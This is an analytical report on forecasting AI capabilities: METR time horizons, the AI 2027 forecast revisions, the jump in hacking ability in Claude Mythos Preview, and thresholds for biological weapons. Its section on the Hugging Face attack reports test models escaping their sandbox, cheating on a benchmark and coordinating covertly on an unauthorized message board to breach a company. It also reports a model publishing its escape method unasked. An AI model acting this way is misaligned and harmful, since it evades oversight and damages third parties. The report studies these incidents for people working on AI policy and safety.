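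METR tries not to measure tasks that split easily into separate parts. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. If Cotra is right, such tasks become rare beyond a few weeks, and a horizon of six months would be hard to measure or even to interpret. A colleague of hers suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. The two were about the same for the tasks METR had used so far, which ran up to about 20 hours, but they could quickly diverge for longer tasks.

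ryan_greenblatt agreed that growth would eventually become faster than exponential, but expected the change to come later. In his view, people who can handle a project of a few months already have the skills for one of a few years, while the skills needed for a day's or a week's work are not enough for several months. He also expected AI to reach that kind of generality at longer tasks than people do. He therefore gave only a 10 or 15% chance that this effect would double his predicted pace before agents could do month-long tasks reliably. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the AI 2027 scenario, gave it about 35%.

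METR's November figures fit steady exponential growth, since METR had already measured a doubling time of 3.6 months on its original tasks for models released from 2024 on. But the figures are a weak test of Cotra's argument, because an agent that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks is still far from completing 80-hour tasks consistently.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research. In it, time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Some of its authors expected slower progress than the scenario shows. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best engineers at any programming task while being much faster and cheaper, was 2030.

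The early results fell short of the AI 2027 scenario. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the scenario's curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes in February 2026, or a little over 2 hours with Barry's adjustment for careless mistakes on short tasks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would have reached 4 hours between late May and mid-August 2026, five to eight months behind the scenario.

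Another commenter pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Models passed 85% between January and April 2026, four to eight months late.

The AI Futures Project tracks how fast events are moving relative to its scenario. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that they were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, so a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Later in 2026, the project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

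Some of the shortfall arose because the forecasters overestimated how much AI tools were already helping experienced programmers. METR had not yet published its study of that effect when they wrote the scenario. In a discussion of the grading, the AI Futures Project said that AI sped up programming in late 2025 by about as much as the forecasters had believed it did in early 2025. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the more recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November to be several months ahead of the scenario.

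FutureSearch, whose forecasters had studied the AI 2027 models and were more conservative, records that during 2025 three of AI 2027's authors moved their dates for a superhuman coder later, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. Forecasts by ryan_greenblatt and Cotra followed the same pattern, with lower expectations after the disappointments of 2025 and higher ones after Claude Opus 4.6.

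Over three months in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company with it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasts changed partly because both men had lowered their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

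Growth from a one-hour horizon to one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings. That is 60 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 44 months at 4, a difference of 16 months. Reducing the requirement from three years to one saves only about six months at the faster rate. The group's model is more complicated than this, but for a target so far away, a modest change in the estimated doubling time changes the forecast more than a threefold change in the target does.

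The authors later gave less weight to time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They now rely most on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. That speedup is harder to measure but easier to connect to the event they want to predict.

### The size and direction of the errors

In the longest-range forecast, made in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, agents would reach 167 hours around July 2027 at the current rate. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, they would reach that horizon in early 2028, before the forecast range begins. Another extrapolation by Kwa and colleagues had given a date of 2027, which now looks much better.

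| Forecast | Made | Basis | Error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt: 8 hours by mid-2025 is plausible | Before August 2025 | Expected gains from more reinforcement learning | 4 to 6 months too early |
| Kwa and colleagues: 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031 | March 2025 | Trend since 2019 | At least a year too late, at the current rate |
| AI 2027: 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | April 2025 | Faster-than-exponential curve | About 5 to 8 months too early |
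| ryan_greenblatt: doublings of 170 days | August 2025 | Average of recent years | About 8 months too late |
| Cotra: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Trend since 2019, adjusted upwards | About 4 months too late |
| Cotra: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | Recent rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.6 | About 3 months too early, at the current rate |

Forecasters who relied on a long-run average expected progress too late, while those who predicted a break from the measured trend, such as a jump from reinforcement learning or a curve that keeps steepening, expected progress too early. But the sample is only six forecasts by a few people who read each other's work, and several of the outcomes are themselves projections.

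The most recent slope does not always give the better forecast. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 at METR's TH1.1 growth rate for models since 2023 gives a horizon of about 36 hours for late November 2026, while the rate for models since 2024 gives about 89 hours. The result was close to the lower figure, so the forecast from the newer data was more than twice the result.

A wrong slope also causes larger errors the further ahead the forecast goes. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 7 months when the true one is 3.6 is off by another 3.4 months for every doubling before the target, whereas an error in the starting level shifts every date by the same few months. Over less than a year, an uncertain starting level can therefore distort a forecast as much as a wrong slope, but for legislation that takes several years, the slope matters far more.

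Naam compared forecasts with everyday work, using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He found that the AI 2027 scenario overstated the length of task that AI could complete at 80% reliability by more than a hundredfold. His figures imply that this length was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By contrast, converting ECI scores into METR's time horizons gives an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September.

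The conversion explains part of this gap. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it is about 4 hours, which is still 20 times the figure for OpenAI's staff. A government that used the curve to plan for job losses could therefore have prepared too early, even though others who used it to plan for advances in software skill prepared too late.

### Is an error of several months acceptable?

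Skeptics can reply that these forecasts were good enough. Nobody predicted that agents would take decades to reach a 40-hour horizon, and the forecasts that have come due missed by less than a year. Forecasters also corrected themselves quickly. Cotra withdrew her prediction seven weeks after making it, and the AI Futures Project planned to revise its dates every quarter. The fast end of Cotra's January range almost exactly matched what METR reported in November, so a regulator who had prepared for the fast end would have been ready.

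This reply is strong where a rule can take effect quickly, for example where an agency already has the power to require tests and only has to decide when. It is weaker where a legislature must first create that power. In arguing for waiting, Ball imagined a dangerous period of perhaps 6 to 18 months in which governments could respond. An eight-month error would use up all of the shorter period and almost half of the longer one. Correcting the forecast quickly doesn't solve this problem, because passing a law takes much longer than changing a forecast.

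The reply also depends on someone still being able to say what will not happen soon, which Cotra thought was becoming difficult. In January 2026, she had given a 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, with no humans needed. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. By March, she again thought 10% was about right. She still considered full automation much more likely in the following three to five years, because AI seemed to lack research judgment and creativity. But she wrote that, for the first time, she could see no solid trend to extrapolate to rule it out in the near term.

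## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability

Time-horizon forecasts cover software work in general, but regulators worry more about particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. This case tests whether the trends at the time gave any warning.

### What Anthropic announced

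Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the program through which the company shared the model. Eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access so they could fix their software. So did more than 40 others that build or maintain critical code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

In a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, nearly all of them without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared that attackers would benefit from such a model as much as defenders, and expected other models to gain the same ability before long.

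No written rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the decision did not come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic assessed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. A separate framework has two tiers of hacking risk, the upper one reserved for models that can run whole cyber operations by themselves and develop new forms of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the somewhat stronger successor, places even that model in the lower tier. The company became worried well before its models reached the upper one.

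Anthropic had some warning. During training it saw signs that the model would have very strong general abilities, so it checked an early version for 24 hours before giving staff wide access on 24 February, six weeks ahead of the announcement. The leap in hacking ability became clear when staff tested the model.

### A higher line with the same slope

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. On this scale, Anthropic's best models had improved along a nearly straight line by about 13.6 points a year, and that trend would have reached roughly 153 in April 2026. Mythos Preview scored about 159, which Anthropic calculated was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. The 95% interval for its score is wide (156 to 163) because few benchmarks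 were hard enough to measure it well, but even the low end is above the line.

Anthropic also tested whether its progress had sped up. It fitted one line to its earlier record-setting models and another to the later ones, and tried three places for the bend between them. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on the bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the steeper line covers only two models, announced two months apart. If Anthropic had finished the second of those models three months later, with the same capabilities, the 4.3 ratio would have been far smaller.

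The steep slope did not last. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old trend line, and Claude Opus 4.8 was also close to it in May. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June, a gain of 2.4 points over Mythos Preview in nine weeks, which is almost exactly the old rate. Anthropic concluded that its progress had returned to its earlier slope from a higher starting point. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", although the tasks were too easy to show the model's limits.

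The jump is also smaller when we compare the model with the whole field. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Its record score on Epoch AI's index in June was within about a point of the trend line for all companies' reasoning models, although Epoch AI included Fable 5 when it fitted the line. Someone extending the industry's line would have roughly predicted the general level that Anthropic reached that month.

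### Writing exploits

A hacker needs to find a flaw in a piece of software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner does not allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) treats these two skills separately because the evidence for a jump is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

Epoch AI used a version of the ECI's method to combine about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a hacking index. Scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. A forecast made before April by extending the line would have predicted a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026, or in July at the low end of the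 interval.

AISI estimates that the time horizon for hacking, meaning the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles about every 3 to 4.7 months, depending on the token budget. Seven months of progress therefore makes it about three to five times as long. This conversion is rough because a model can be further ahead on one measure than on the other. Lyptus Research, which also studies time horizons for hacking, supplied two of the test sets in Epoch AI's index. METR's estimate of Mythos Preview's general time horizon was too uncertain to show whether the model was ahead of trend.

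The benchmarks available in April were too easy to show how large the jump was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 challenges from Cybench, ten times each, and it solved all of them every time. For a while, the model looked no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both scored close to the maximum on several tests. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

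ExploitBench, one of the harder benchmarks that came out later, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and awards up to 16 points for each. Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 points, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.8 and 4.4 for GPT-5.5. A paper on exploit writing, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, describes the rapid emergence of the ability as "itself a central finding".

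### Could the general score have predicted this?

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser shows the sharpest contrast between models. A model starts with crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of Firefox and has 250 attempts to turn one into a working exploit. It attacks a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine that lacks some of the usual protections. An attempt earns partial credit if it gains some control without completing the attack. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at exploiting these flaws. The table gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. It also includes CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions.

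| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| General score, Anthropic's scale | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

The share of working exploits jumps, while partial control rises more steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared all-or-nothing scoring with gradual measures.

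We can use the ECI formula to check whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than its general score implies. The two Opus models' scores determine how steeply each result rises with the general score. Extending those curves by 2.8 points gives Mythos Preview 87% on CyberGym, 97% for partial control and 86% for working exploits. Its actual results were slightly lower on all three, so its hacking ability may simply reflect its general ability. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic similarly attributes the model's hacking skills to strong coding and reasoning.

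This check is rough, because the two Opus models are only 1.4 points apart, less than the uncertainty in either score. Both also came out after Mythos Preview, so a forecaster in March had only Opus 4.6's two successes, and nobody can predict how steep a curve will be from a result so close to zero. Anderljung and colleagues had argued that a smooth measure is much easier to find after a jump than before it, and that was true here.

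The success rate for working exploits rises so steeply with general ability that ordinary progress would also have produced a jump. On these figures, a rise of three to four points in general ability takes the success rate from 10% to 90%, and Anthropic's old trend line rises by that much in about three months. Even a regulator who had forecast general ability exactly would have had about three months between a model that rarely succeeds at this task and one that nearly always does.

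### Finding flaws

The number of discovered flaws also appears to have risen sharply. Epoch AI found that 21 major organizations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

But the organizations had also begun to search much harder, with up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic and more from a similar program at OpenAI. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE reports that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples.

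The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most carefully checked software in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

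Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which compares models without the extra spending, also shows a jump mostly in exploiting flaws. Models search about 830 parts of open-source programs for unknown flaws, with no hints, and try to exploit what they find. Mythos Preview crashed the program in 77% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 62%, a modest difference. But Mythos Preview took full control in 12 cases, and Opus 4.8 in none.

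Exploit writing still makes the search for flaws more useful, because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. Maintainers then spend less time on each report. The number of flaws found per dollar doesn't measure this saved time, which could matter more to a defender with a small staff than the number of flaws.

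### How much came from the model's size?

Skeptics cite two benchmark results that are weak evidence against a jump in hacking ability. Mythos Preview scored about as well as earlier progress would have predicted on CyberGym and on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, so even a much better model would have had little room to score higher. CTI-REALM tests whether a model can write rules for detecting attacks, which is defensive work, and Epoch AI had results only for the early version of Mythos Preview.

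A better argument for the skeptics is that Mythos Preview was probably larger than the models used to fit the trend. Larger models are usually more capable, so one from a new size class should perform above a trend fitted to smaller ones. The jump would then come mainly from pretraining, and anyone who knew Anthropic's plans could have expected it.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old line and concludes that Mythos Preview was above it because of its extra size. He adds that Anthropic probably tested Mythos Preview for longer before announcing it. Anthropic's prices also suggest that Mythos Preview is much larger, although companies do not set prices by size alone. Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the $5 and $25 that *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* lists for Opus 4.7.

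Model size cannot explain the whole jump. The early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5 in hacking, or 3 months ahead of the trend, while the version Anthropic shared in April was 7 months ahead. If both came from the same pretrained model, which is likely, about 4 months of the lead came from later training. Outside testers also found that the April version completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, while an early version failed to complete it. Some of that gain could come from larger token budgets, since the early version was still improving when it reached its token limit.

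Models smaller than Mythos soon reached the same level. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's scale, which made it the first Opus model on the Mythos line, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5*. It cost half as much as the Mythos-class model it matched. Anthropic may have used the larger model to help train the smaller one, in which case size still mattered indirectly.

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI tools had not contributed much, and gave outside reviewers some of the details. It has not said publicly what the advances were or whether they changed pretraining or post-training. The available evidence suggests that the model's size explains much of the jump in general ability and that later training added a good deal to the hacking ability, but nobody outside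 the company can measure how much each contributed.

The kind of rule that would have caught Mythos Preview depends on where its lead came from. A threshold based on training computation missed much of the gain from the first reasoning models, but it would have worked quite well for Mythos Preview if the lead came from larger pretraining. A regulator could also have asked developers, without forecasting anything, whether they were training a model much larger than any before it.

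### How dangerous was the new level?

AISI tests hacking on simulated networks with the kinds of weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. Anthropic's system card estimates that this would take an expert more than 10 hours, while Epoch AI has since described it as several working days of work, so estimates of how long hacking tasks take people are uncertain too. Mythos 5 succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as its predecessor.

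These networks have no defenders who respond to an attack. When AISI built a similar network with basic protections, such as anti-virus software on every machine, no model it had tested by June completed the attack, though the best reached step 21 of 23. AISI judged that both Mythos models could attack small companies with weak security once they were inside the network. It remained unclear how much further the models could go against a well-defended target, and therefore how close they were to a hazard threshold.

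The danger also depends on who has access. In July, AISI and Irregular estimated that GLM 5.2, an open model that anyone can download, hacked about as well as Anthropic's models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Defenders could once have used that gap to estimate how long they had to prepare. Epoch AI warns that the same gap may not apply to Mythos Preview, because open models would have to make the same jump.

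### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. They were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploit writing, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

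The next day, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the details of the incident would have been hard to predict but that the ability was no surprise. Several independent benchmarks had shown that the best models could find unknown flaws, write exploits for them and combine several in one attack. A later post by the same author, *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* (abstatisticalconsulting), confirmed that the attack needed no abilities beyond those Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol already had.

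That conclusion came from testing finished models, and extending the earlier trend would not have led to it. On Epoch AI's hacking index, both models scored far above their predecessors' trend line, which would have reached Mythos Preview's level only around November. A government that kept testing new models would have known by July that such an attack was possible, while one that relied on a forecast from early 2026 would probably have expected it several months later.

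The agents' behavior surprised even specialists. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in his summary of the investigation that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, took part in the wider activity. The scale and the cooperation surprised Cotra. The introduction to her interview in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* quotes the view that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

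Hacking benchmarks could not have predicted this, because they measure whether a model succeeds at breaking into a system when asked, not how often it will do so unasked or whether many copies will work together. There were some precedents for models taking unrequested actions. When AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to get into the testing system itself. After testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox, it went on to publish details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

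Behavioral tests had already missed such actions. Anthropic admitted in April that it had not known how risky early versions of Mythos Preview were when it first let staff use them. It had trouble making its automated tests imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the worst incidents happened. There was also no measured trend to extrapolate for cooperation among hundreds of agents.

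There were more direct signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Anyone watching the agents' activity closely could have noticed the message board before the attack, without knowing where the models stood on any trend.

Outsiders had little chance to do so. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that the company never intended to release and that ran without the safeguards of its public products. Epoch AI could infer from published results that weaker models were capable of the attack, but it had no score for the prototype itself.

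## Biological weapons: knowing the trend without knowing the danger level

Testers can watch a model break into a simulated company network, but nobody can safely test whether a model could help build a working biological weapon. Companies have to judge the danger from evidence that is safe to gather, such as exam questions, expert opinion and laboratory work with harmless materials. Biology is therefore a good case for examining the second reply to the argument from trends, that even someone who could forecast test scores perfectly would not know when models will become dangerous.

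### Why a perfect forecast still leaves a range of dates

The date depends on the path of ability over time and on the position of the hazard threshold. Suppose we could measure both as time horizons. If the best models have a horizon of h today, the horizon doubles every d months, and danger begins at a horizon of H, the time left is

d × log₂(H / h).

METR estimates h and d but not H. If we know H only to within a factor of 10, the ends of the range are about 3.3 doublings apart (log₂ 10). That gap is 12 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months and 23 months at a doubling time of 7 months, even if the estimates of h and d are exactly right.

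For example, suppose the horizon is 40 hours today, roughly the level METR reported in November 2026, and danger begins somewhere between 100 and 1,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Earliest danger date | Latest danger date | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5 months away | 17 months away | 12 months |
| 7 months | 9 months away | 33 months away | 23 months |

Faster progress halves the width of the range but also halves the time before the earliest date. A government that needs nine months to pass a law would be just in time for the earliest date at the slower rate and about four months late at the faster one. Better forecasting would not help, because the example already assumes a perfect forecast. Actual forecasts of METR's trend were off by three months to about a year, so an uncertain threshold can matter at least as much as an uncertain trend.

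The factor of 10 is only an illustration. METR's hours measure software work, and nobody knows how to convert them into help with a pathogen. The threshold also differs between novices and state laboratories, and it rises if the companies that make DNA to order screen their customers better.

### Where the companies drew their lines

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new types of weapon, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit.

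Neither definition includes a number, and companies began to act on the lower level before they knew whether any model had reached it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters that block dangerous biology requests and with tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had not established that it had. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology. That rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could.

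In September 2026, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it treated its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as having passed. The best time horizon on software tasks had grown roughly tenfold since Opus 4 came out, so a factor of 10 may not be too large an estimate of our uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Anthropic also had less reason to settle the question once its safeguards were in place, because the answer would no longer change what it did.

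The higher level, CB-2, became difficult to judge in June 2026. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and placed the model near the border. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. So Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5, the public version, filters that block frontier biology research, even though it did not yet classify the model as CB-2 under its policy.

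Two weeks before that release, Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold, saying the new version would better track the threat it was concerned about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to apply to models that could "significantly help" with new weapons and now applies to those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model can now give a great deal of help without reaching the threshold. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes close to the old wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Someone who had forecast Mythos 5's abilities perfectly at the start of 2026 could still have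 been wrong about how Anthropic would classify it.

### Benchmark scores and expert exercises

The best models score well above human experts on benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, experts average 22%, while Mythos 5 scored 56% and the earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. On one of two longer virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out steps that earn marks. Mythos 5 did no better than Mythos Preview on these tests, yet experts who probed it for dangerous uses described it as the strongest model they had evaluated.

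Anthropic therefore relies heavily on exercises with people. In one, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without one did better than all three that had one, which suggested that Mythos 5 had made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

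This was Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2, but it rests on six teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Mythos 5.1 was a little more capable than Mythos 5, so the reversal probably came from chance or from differences between the biologists.

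Expert opinion varied just as much. Anthropic asked reviewers to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two of three chemists gave it a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist), and the third gave it a 0.

The main evidence against CB-2 was that the models rarely produced new ideas and had poor judgment. Mythos 5 often carried out plans containing flaws it had already identified, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it retract optimistic estimates. Anthropic also could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. Anthropic gave less weight to the impressive results because, in its experience, AI models do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

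Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's latest exercises, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15 days cannot be compared with the 40 to 95 days for Mythos 5 because the tasks were different, so these exercises do not yet provide a trend a forecaster could extend.

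Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it. His question matters for the argument from trends, because nobody can forecast when a score will cross a threshold if the company has not said what score the threshold is. He also doubted that this method would detect a sudden improvement in advance.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on how AI affects beginners' performance comes from a randomized trial in a working laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to work with ordinary internet access and 77 to use leading AI models as well. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks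 modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, but both groups had four hours of general training in using AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The AI group could use models without biology filters, including the Claude Opus 4 series, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so the trial also provides a check on Anthropic's decision a month earlier to treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous.

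The main measure was how many people completed all three of the central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others succeeded. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, those rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference.

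Hong and colleagues found more signs that AI helped when they looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. They then combined the results in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could also make success less likely.

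This result surprised the people who had tried to predict it. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. In both forecasts, AI more than doubled the success rate. The forecasters could already see that models outscored experts on biology benchmarks, but they could not tell from those scores how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

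Several explanations are possible. Beginners may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analyzing genetic sequences. Laboratory skill is also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

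The trial gives skeptics good evidence that a model can outscore experts on a benchmark without crossing the hazard threshold for novices. It is weaker evidence that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also received a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so real attackers would face obstacles the trial left out. But attackers might be better at using AI than people with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

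Even a precise result would not settle whether Opus 4 had reached CB-1, because Anthropic has not said how large an increase counts as significant help. If only one beginner in 15 would succeed without AI, and AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, people can reasonably disagree about whether that help is significant.

The trial also covers only novices. Anthropic's chemists got more out of Mythos 5 the more expertise they had, and a trial with undergraduates cannot measure that effect. A model could become dangerous in the hands of trained scientists well before it helps beginners much.

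### Setting the line early

Skeptics can answer that a regulator does not need to know the exact threshold, because it can choose a lower one that is almost certainly safe and require safeguards from there, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. In the example above, safeguards that start at a 100-hour horizon would be in place before the danger begins, wherever in the range that is. They might be unnecessary for up to 12 months at the faster doubling time and 23 months at the slower one. Rapid progress therefore reduces the burden of this caution, because models soon reach the level at which the safeguards are needed.

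In biology, the main drawback of caution is blocked research. Anthropic deliberately set cautious filters when it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards, which also cover hacking, took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It kept blocking work that could serve both medicine and weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

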